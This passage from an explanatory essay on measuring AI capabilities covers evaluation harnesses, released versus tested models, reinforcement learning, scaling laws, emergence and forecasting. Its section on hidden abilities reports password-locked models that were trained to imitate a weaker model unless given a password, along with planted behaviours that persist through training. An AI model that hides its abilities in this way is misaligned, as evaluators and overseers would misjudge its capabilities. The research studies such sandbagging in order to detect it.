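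In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, this result suggests that models can choose individual moves very well when they are given the position, and that losing track of the discs was therefore a large part of the problem. It isn't a clean test, because voting also removed errors and Apple had studied other models. It also doesn't show that the small model can solve the 20-disc puzzle, because a program divided up the work, stored the position and counted the votes.

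A harness can take over still more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people in short stories believe or want. Each strong model saw a sample of 195 questions with their answers and could write any code. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

The gains came mainly from replacing unreliable reasoning with ordinary code, sending each benchmark's questions to its own procedure, and forcing answers into the required format. Getting the weaker model to reason for longer mattered less. If a model produced the right answer in the wrong format, correcting the format shows an ability it already had, but when code works out what a character believes, the model no longer needs that ability. In one of the four benchmarks, the best harnesses reduced the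 questions to rules that gave the answers.

We could measure how much the harness contributes by running it with a much weaker model. If the score barely changed, the harness would account for most of it. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini gained more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini started with a higher score and had less room to improve, so this doesn't establish how much the harness contributes.

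In the extreme case, the added material contains part of the answer. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gave six small models questions they had got wrong, with some of the steps already solved. One was a school maths question about how much Janet earns from selling eggs. A model that fails it may succeed once the prompt states that she uses 7 eggs and has 9 left to sell, but then it only has to multiply 9 by the price of $2. When the researchers replaced the supplied values with uninformative text, accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%.

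An and colleagues write that the higher scores do not reflect improved capability, and they use the scores to find the step at which a model fails. This is a sensible use of such help. It shows that the model can do the remaining steps, but gives little evidence about whether it can do the whole task.

The rough test for prompts, how much of the added material would be useless for any other task, also works for harnesses. Preserved reasoning and compaction would help with almost any long task. The voting in the Hanoi system is general too, but its rule for choosing moves works for only one puzzle. Much of what the strong models wrote was specific to four benchmarks, and the number of eggs Janet has left helps with only one question.

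### Tested and released versions

Sometimes the tested system has different weights from the one people can use, as well as a different setup. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and ARC Prize tested a preview on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December.

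The model and the amount of computation had both changed, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Anyone who read "o3 scores 87.5%" in December and bought access in April would have been badly misled about what they were getting.

In April 2025, Meta cited a second-place ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, which ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Meta had tuned the ranked version for conversation and labelled it "experimental", but it shared a name with the version people could download, and many readers took the ranking to describe the download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it.

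A model's name can be ambiguous even in careful studies. The UK institute has tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues' results come from the newer one, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. "Mythos Preview completes the attack" could therefore be true or false depending on which version the speaker means.

### Where the model ends

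Harding and Sharadin, who analyse capability as success when a model tries, also offer a rule for deciding what belongs to the model. It makes sense to treat a feature of the model's surroundings as part of the model if testers hold it fixed across all evaluations, but it is a background condition if they vary it. Harding and Sharadin therefore identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts, sampling methods and even the tokeniser as conditions, since researchers sometimes change each of these. They add that a very complex harness can amount to a new model.

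The rule gives sensible results in several of these cases. The two versions of Maverick have different weights, so they are different models regardless of what Meta calls them. Astra is the same model in both harnesses, because ARC Prize changed the harness but not the weights. A company's product always uses the same harness, so the harness is part of what we are describing. The Hanoi system is probably best treated as a new system with a small model inside it.

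But the rule makes the boundary depend on testers' habits. Suppose everyone tested models with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The limit would then count as part of each model, and a low score would show what the model can do. Once a single laboratory tried 5 million tokens, the limit would become a background condition, and the same low score would show much less, even though the model hadn't changed. Harding and Sharadin consider the boundary largely a convention and choose the one most useful for evaluation. Their rule makes clear what a claim is about once testers have chosen what to vary, but it doesn't determine what they should vary.

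### Counting only what users can get

An alternative criterion would count success only under conditions available to the system's users. This is attractive because it excludes the cases that seem most misleading. No customer could use the o3 preview or download the experimental Maverick, and most people with a hard medical or historical question have nobody to tell the model that its first answer was wrong.

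It also makes the provider's harness more relevant to many of Astra's users than the standard one. OpenAI says it preserves reasoning and uses compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, and argues that tests should match these settings. A developer who builds a harness without these features may get results closer to the standard score.

The answer depends on which user we mean. A subscriber with a monthly allowance can't use 100 million tokens on one task, but a large company or a government can. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores across the whole range of budgets, to show what both well-funded groups and people with few resources could achieve.

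"Available" is also ambiguous. A prompt that nobody has thought of is available in the sense that any user could type it. If someone found it and it doubled the model's score, we would normally say they had discovered something the model could already do. A criterion that counted only the prompts users actually write would describe the model's propensities and leave out this capability.

If a company doubled its customers' token limit, the criterion would imply that the model had gained new abilities even though its weights hadn't changed. That sounds wrong about the model but right about the product, which could now finish tasks that used to hit the limit.

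## When further training reveals an ability and when it adds one

Suppose the adding model gets every sum in base 9 wrong (in base 9, 5 + 6 is written as 12). After its developers train it on some worked examples, it gets new base-9 sums right. The trained model can clearly add in base 9, but it is less clear whether the earlier model could, because training changed the weights, which a larger budget or a better harness doesn't do.

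If the training only brought out an ability already in the weights, then the earlier model had the capability but lacked the propensity, and a better prompt might have shown this. If the training supplied the ability, the earlier model couldn't add in base 9, however quickly it learned. The difference also matters to a safety tester who reports that a model can't do something dangerous. If the ability is already in the weights, a user who finds the right prompt will prove her wrong. Otherwise her report is correct as long as nobody trains the model further.

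### Abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers usually don't know for certain what a model could do before further training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the ability through further training without the password, using the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

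On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. Training on one category of maths problems also restored performance on the others. One worked solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of different problems, so in these cases the training must have revealed an ability rather than added it.

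Recovery fell short in three situations:

- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than its teacher but often stayed far below its hidden level.
- When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them closely.
- When there were no demonstrations, only a reward for correct answers, training recovered most of the ability on code but did worse on maths. The model that the locked one imitated was so bad at maths that there were few correct answers to reward.

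A tester who tried only the last method could easily have concluded that the model was bad at maths, though it did well with the password. So failing to bring out an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially if the tester has no good examples to train on. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) similarly reports that planted behaviours can stay hidden through many kinds of further training and appear clearly only after a specific one.

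Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than deliberately hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly trained their models to be good at the task before hiding the ability, which probably made it easier to recover. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

### What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

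Developers often improve a model's reasoning by having it write many answers to problems, checking the answers with a program, and adjusting the weights to make the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this form of reinforcement learning gives models new abilities.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. For maths, they mainly used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, depending on the benchmark, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

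The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which lacked this training, caught up and usually moved ahead when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved before and after 450 steps of training.

| Problems | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
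|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, new problems | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American maths competition. Its base model solved those 19 and four others.

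Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser with 1,024 tries has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one. The researchers therefore removed problems whose answers a model could guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found that the base model had reached a valid solution to five of the six it got right. Six problems is a very small sample, but the programming results followed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is hard to guess.

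Even if training sharpened what was already in the base model, it doesn't follow that the base model could already solve these problems in the usual sense. A model with an even chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts succeeds on only about one attempt in 370. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success for a capability, and by that standard the training added a good deal. But a valid solution hundreds of words long isn't a fluke like UNIFORM's, so the base model's weights must already have held most of what the solution needed.

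Several trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B were exceptions, scoring slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. The best scored 97.4%, against 96.2% for the base model. *Distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, also kept a model well ahead of its base model even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore accept that further training can add abilities, and doubt only that current reinforcement learning does.

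### Problems the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on a Flash game, so that no model could have seen its programs in training. On one family of puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

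Pass-or-fail rewards alone had no effect because every attempt failed, so there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions slightly, though it stayed below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The rate remained below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

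The original model had failed all 12,800 attempts across the 100 test problems. This puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000, with 95% confidence. The result can't show that the rate was zero rather than, say, one in a million. But if one in a million were enough to say the model already had the ability, even UNIFORM would have almost every ability.

Other work suggests that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of simpler ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a base model couldn't do a search task, but learned to do it after the researchers mixed easier versions into the training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning can amplify old skills, and can create new ones only if the model has already learned the component skills.

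The evidence on maths problems is harder to interpret, partly because of chance. If a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 128 times in a row. After those failures, the same model still has a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 128 attempts, without any further training. A study that follows only the unsolved problems should therefore rerun the base model as well.

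In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They trained a small Qwen model separately on easy and hard maths problems. The share of OlympiadBench competition problems it solved within 128 attempts rose from 68.8% to 69.9% after training on hard problems and fell to 66.4% after training on easy ones. The gain is small, and on Minerva even training on hard problems lowered the score slightly.

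When they continued the training on hard problems for four times as long, the overall share fell. The model forgot how to solve some easier problems, but it solved more and more of those its base model had never solved. Chance alone wouldn't explain this steady rise, which didn't occur when they trained on the full mixture. Nguyen and colleagues think the forgetting hides real gains in maths, where the base model can already solve many problems that it could forget. On unfamiliar puzzles like those of Sun and colleagues, the base model starts near zero, so the gains are easy to see.

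Two other papers from 2026 fit this explanation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also found that some problems became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, and that training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its coverage above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* found that problems a base model solves only occasionally are at particular risk of being lost.

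The claim that reinforcement learning never adds new abilities now looks too strong, though sharpening seems to account for most of the improvement on familiar maths problems. Most of these experiments used small open models and far less training than the leading companies can afford, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning adds to the best current models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

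Differences in preparation can also make one model look more capable than another. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the set of school maths questions.

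The researchers then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gaps almost vanished, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already practised this kind of task. A model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing the ones on the test, so this is different from training on leaked test questions.

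As a check, the researchers trained copies of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The gap between the two groups resembled the one between newer and older models, and it disappeared after both groups received further training. Training models on practice material before testing also changed their rankings on GSM8K, by 7.7 places on average and by 21 at most.

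Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and everyone took it up. The researchers likewise recommend preparing every model equally before comparing them. But two runners who are equally fast after a month in the mountains may not have been equally fast before it. Equal preparation shows what models can do after training, so we need other evidence to say what they could already do.

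There is evidence that further training revealed an existing ability on MMLU. When the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter, the newer models had no significant lead even without extra training. The older models apparently knew about as much but were worse at the multiple-choice format. There is no similar result for GSM8K, and training on 600,000 maths problems could teach a model a lot of maths.

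Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used much less outside information. They gave each model a single question with its answer, then trained it on the benchmark's questions, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B further trained for reasoning were an average of 27 points ahead of the base model. After all the models went through this procedure, the gap almost disappeared, though a distilled model kept its lead.

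This is better evidence that the base model already had most of the ability, because apart from one example, the only correct answers in the training were ones the model produced itself. The improvement also carried over to questions the researchers had held back. The paper agrees with Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities and that distillation adds new ones.

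### Three criteria

One way to judge whether a model already had an ability is by how much data the training needed. Column addition in base 9 has 162 cases (9 × 9 digit pairs, each with or without a carry), and a worked two-digit sum covers two of them. If ten examples are enough, they cover at most 20 cases, and the model must get the rest from something it already had. A few thousand examples could cover most of the cases many times over. A tester can check whether those examples could supply the whole ability by training a copy with random weights on them and seeing whether it learns too.

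However, fast learning isn't the same as already knowing. A person who adds well in base 10 might learn base 9 in a few minutes, and we would still say she had learned something. There is also no obvious cut-off between revealing an ability and adding one. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), models finetuned on less data had to be stronger to do better than chance on a test of grammar.

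A second criterion is whether success spreads to cases outside the training. Sun and colleagues' model solved new puzzles of the family it had trained on, which shows that it learned a general method instead of memorising programs, but it could have learned that method during the training. Spread is better evidence of an earlier ability when the new cases need knowledge that the training didn't contain. For example, if practice on biology questions raises a model's score in law, the model probably had the legal knowledge before the practice.

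The third criterion is whether the mechanism predates the training. Models trained on base-10 addition tend to represent remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, but the last digit of a base-9 sum is a remainder after division by 9. If components that compute this remainder appear only after the training, the training added at least that part. Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed models' internal representations very little, and much less than training on written solutions did, which suggests that it mainly reuses existing mechanisms. But a small change can connect two existing parts that had never worked together, which may produce an ability that neither part had alone.

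The criteria can conflict. The person learning base 9 needs little data but may need a new method. The locked maths model already had its mechanism, yet reinforcement learning with plenty of attempts did poorly at bringing it out. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised the share of problems a model solved within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%, while simple classifiers that read its internal activity got no better at detecting planted reasoning mistakes. They conclude that the knowledge was already there. That is plausible for the 94.5%, but the ability to solve the extra problems might be new, and a measure of how well the model represents mistakes could easily miss a change in how it finds solutions.

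When the criteria conflict, it helps to look at what the model does before the further training. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the ability, such as a dictionary in a test of translation. Success after very little training is a good reason to look for such a prompt. If nobody finds one, the tester can still write "this model learns to add in base 9 from ten examples". The evidence supports that present-tense claim about the earlier model, but the claim doesn't mean that the model adds in base 9.

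## Predicting a model from smaller or earlier models

Unlike a model that has been trained further, a model that hasn't been built can't be tested, so claims about the next model in a series are based on smaller or earlier ones. People use the same methods on finished models, inferring what a model can do from the computation used to train it or from its release date.

### From size and data to loss

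In the first and longest stage of training, *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens predicted, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

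A *scaling law* is a formula for how loss falls as training grows. The best known is from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

- *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Even an ideal predictor has some loss, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways.
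- *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss that comes from limited data.

Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from training runs they have already done. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates were 1.69, 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28, which give these predictions:

| Parameters | Training tokens | *E* | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
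|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Pretraining takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so the last model needs almost 5,000 times as much computation as the first.

The formula is most reliable near the training runs it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions for larger models got worse as the gap in computation between those models and the fitted runs grew. *E* is especially hard to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to several independent samples of small training runs. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of *E* varied widely, and so did the long-range predictions.

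Still, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

### From loss to test scores

People use models to do tasks, so a forecaster who has predicted a model's loss must then use it to predict how well the model will do them. OpenAI attempted this too, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

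The report also describes a test on which extrapolation would have failed badly. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did very well.

One company's account of its own successes doesn't show how often the second step works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that compared models of different sizes. On 18 of them (39%), scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

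Ten of these tasks also appeared in a second study, and three showed a different trend there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one study but went up and down in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in the study whose models covered a narrow range of losses. So a missing trend sometimes means only that the researchers had too little data. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

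There is already some evidence for this. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict scores directly from computation:

−log *Q* = *G*/*C*ᵍ

Here *Q* is the share of correct answers (adjusted for guessing in multiple-choice tests), *C* is the computation used in training, and *G* and *g* are constants fitted to each benchmark. For example, if one model gets 40% right and another trained with ten times the computation gets 50%, the formula predicts 59% after another tenfold increase and 67% after a third.

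They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

These are good predictions, but the conditions were favourable. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model themselves with the same method, and they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. The formula is therefore little help in predicting performance on a task that every smaller model fails. The 6.7-fold increase is also small compared with the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast.

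Predictions tend to get much worse when the method of training changes. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the common practice of using a fitted S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from loss. On families of models that the curves hadn't been fitted to, the errors were around four times as large as on new runs of models from the fitted families, even though the researchers supplied the true loss at each point. Their own method, a small neural network, had an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the curves. But it needs data from the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest, so it can't forecast a model whose training hasn't started.

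### Whether the pattern lasts

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation after the usual further training. They collected results for thousands of openly available models and, for each of six benchmarks, drew a curve that 98% of the models fell below. They then checked whether 98% of the models released in the following months also fell below each curve.

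On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models that fell below the curve was within 2 points of the target. This result alone doesn't rule out curves that are far too high, because every new model would fall below such a curve and the error would still be only 2 points. But a second measure, which does penalise curves that are too high, also stayed stable on those four. On the hardest maths problems, more of the newer models beat the curve than expected, at least in the earliest comparison, probably because developers had found better ways to train models for maths.

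The newer models weren't used to draw the curves, so this tested whether the relationship lasts. Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups only over the range of computation that both covered, so the results don't show whether the relationship holds for larger models.

The curves also describe what the best few models achieve. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate for the hardest maths problems is 54%, but a particular model with that much computation could score far lower. Before further training, models with more computation often scored below models with less.

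### Sudden gains

Predicting a model's performance on a task from smaller models is hardest when none of them can do the task at all. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if it is absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones, often abruptly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a series of models adds numbers whose sums have ten digits, and each digit is right independently of the others. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of completely correct sums rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a sudden jump when researchers count only completely correct sums.

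Counting correct digits therefore helps a forecaster predict an ability. But a user needs every digit of a sum to be right. If the model gets 80% of digits right, it gets about one sum in nine right, and its steady progress doesn't mean it can already add.

A smoother score doesn't always make a larger model's results easier to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains that multiple-choice results depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and each of three wrong answers less than that. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but one of the wrong answers 45%. The larger model picks the wrong answer even though it gives the right one a higher probability than the small model did.

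Others think some of the jumps are real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the reply of Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appeared only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and that the threshold remained when they used smoother scores.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation, in which luck plays a large part. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of network 200 times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others mostly failing.

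The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained one network of each size, as researchers normally do, could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seed. The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error.

They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers and training it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, some of the 80 runs scored close to zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while the rest did about as well as guessing or better. All the runs of a model three times larger were in the second group.

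These networks are tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times to see how much the seed matters. But when results split like this, an average is a misleading forecast, because an expected score of 50% might mean that only half of all runs would learn to add.

### Models with equal loss

Researchers might not need to predict capabilities one at a time. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss. This is supposed to hold even if the models differ in size or design, and even for capabilities that nobody could have named in advance. A researcher who shows that a new design reaches a given loss with less compute could then conclude that it also needs less compute to reach the same capabilities, whatever they turn out to be.

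Lourie, Cho and colleagues mostly assume this, but they checked it on a few easy tasks by comparing two designs. The scores of both followed the same trend against loss.

Other results suggest that the correspondence is only approximate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites 2023 work in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, the runs' losses on ordinary text formed a single smooth cluster, but their scores on the multiple-choice questions split into two clusters. An average over all text can hide such differences, and Hu and colleagues predicted scores better when they used the losses on individual tokens.

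If the correspondence between loss and capabilities were exact, we would have good support for saying that an untested model can now do whatever a tested model with the same data and the same loss can do. But this wouldn't help with a model whose loss is expected to be lower than any so far, because there would be no tested model to compare it with. We could predict its loss accurately and still not know what it would be able to do.

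It wouldn't help much in comparing different companies' products either, since the companies train on different data. They also train their models a great deal further after pretraining, which can change what a model does in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

### Trends over time

Forecasters who don't know how much computation the next model will use can extrapolate from release dates instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

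If that continues, the best model in October 2028 will be at about 4.4 units. Ho and colleagues translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These can't be 40-hour working weeks, because their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units, which is 48 working weeks or 11 weeks of round-the-clock time. The models they used to fit the formula had horizons of a few hours at most, so the conversion is itself a long extrapolation.

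They call their forecast naive because it takes no account of what drives the trend. Models get better because companies spend more on computation and find better ways to train, and the trend will continue only if companies keep doing both.

METR's time horizons can be used to test such a trend. In early 2025, METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months (207 days). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026, and METR measured its horizon at 719 minutes. The table shows what someone would have predicted for that date from two starting points and two doubling times.

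| Starting point | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 191 minutes | 888 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 320 minutes | 409 minutes | 565 minutes |

The forecast of 191 minutes was too low by a factor of nearly four. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so measurement noise alone probably doesn't explain the miss. The two models' figures come from before and after a revision of METR's method, but METR says its March 2026 correction changed recent models' horizons by at most about 20%.

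The 89-day rate predicts much better from the same starting point, but nobody could have used it in February 2025, because METR published it in January 2026, after seeing most of the year's results. A fairer test starts from Opus 4.5, the latest model in METR's January figures. From there, the two rates predict 409 and 565 minutes. Both are inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from this one result which rate was right.

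Even a trend based on six years of models produced a forecast that was too low within a year. Someone who used that trend to describe AI in early 2026 would have underestimated it considerably. Someone using a faster trend could just as easily overestimate AI in a year when progress slows. In both cases the model was available to test, and testing it was more accurate than extrapolating.

### What a perfect predictor would know

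Another argument doesn't use trends at all. It starts from what a model would have to be like if it predicted text perfectly.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument that predicting text well requires understanding whatever produced it. His example was a detective novel whose last page has the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the next word well, a model has to follow the plot, weigh the clues and work out who did it. People often conclude that today's models, which predict text quite well, must understand the world to some degree.

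Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. For example, some web pages list a *hash*, a scrambled code computed from a piece of text, followed by the text. Anyone can compute the hash from the text, but a model that reads the page in order has to predict the text from the hash, and good hash functions are practically impossible to reverse. A perfect predictor of the internet would therefore have abilities that no human has. Yudkowsky concluded that the prediction task does not limit a model to human ability, though he accepted that GPT-4 fell short of people in many ways.

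Both arguments work well against the claim that a system trained "only" to predict words could never learn anything about the world. If the murderer's name depends on the clues, using the clues to predict it lowers the loss, and training rewards whatever lowers the loss. But neither argument is enough to support a claim about present models.

A very good predictor can entirely lack an ability that perfect prediction requires. Yudkowsky's own example is reversing secure hashes. If present models could do, to some degree, everything a perfect predictor could do, they could reverse secure hashes to some degree. There is no good reason to think they can, except for hashes they have memorised.

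A loss close to the ideal also doesn't show that a model has a particular ability. The largest model in the table of predicted losses is within 0.25 of the ideal. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model that can't add spreads its guesses evenly over 100 possible answers. Its loss on each of those tokens is 4.6 higher than that of a model that can add, but this raises its average loss over all text by only 0.0000046. That is less than 1/50,000 of the remaining gap of 0.25, so the model could close nearly all of the gap without learning to add.

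A model can also predict well using a different method from the one we expect. For example, the models trained on planetary orbits predicted trajectories well, apparently without learning Newton's laws.

"To some degree" also makes the conclusion too weak to be very useful. Even a program that has learned only that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" has picked up a fact about the world. We usually want to know whether a model has a particular piece of understanding and can use it in new cases. The experiment that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento gave evidence of that kind. This evidence came from examining the model and doesn't depend on any argument about perfect predictors.

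### When a prediction can replace a test

When a model doesn't exist yet, all of this evidence supports only a forecast about it, though some of these forecasts are good. During GPT-4's training, OpenAI could reasonably have said that the model would solve most of a certain group of programming problems, but not that it already solved them, because the finished model didn't exist.

Testing a model usually costs far less than training it, so relying on a prediction alone is rarely justified. But some tests are slow, expensive or dangerous to run in full, and a company may have to decide what to do before the results are in. In those cases, a prediction can partly substitute for a test if the model belongs to a series trained in the same way, earlier predictions for the same task were accurate when extrapolating about as far, and smaller models already sometimes succeed at the task.

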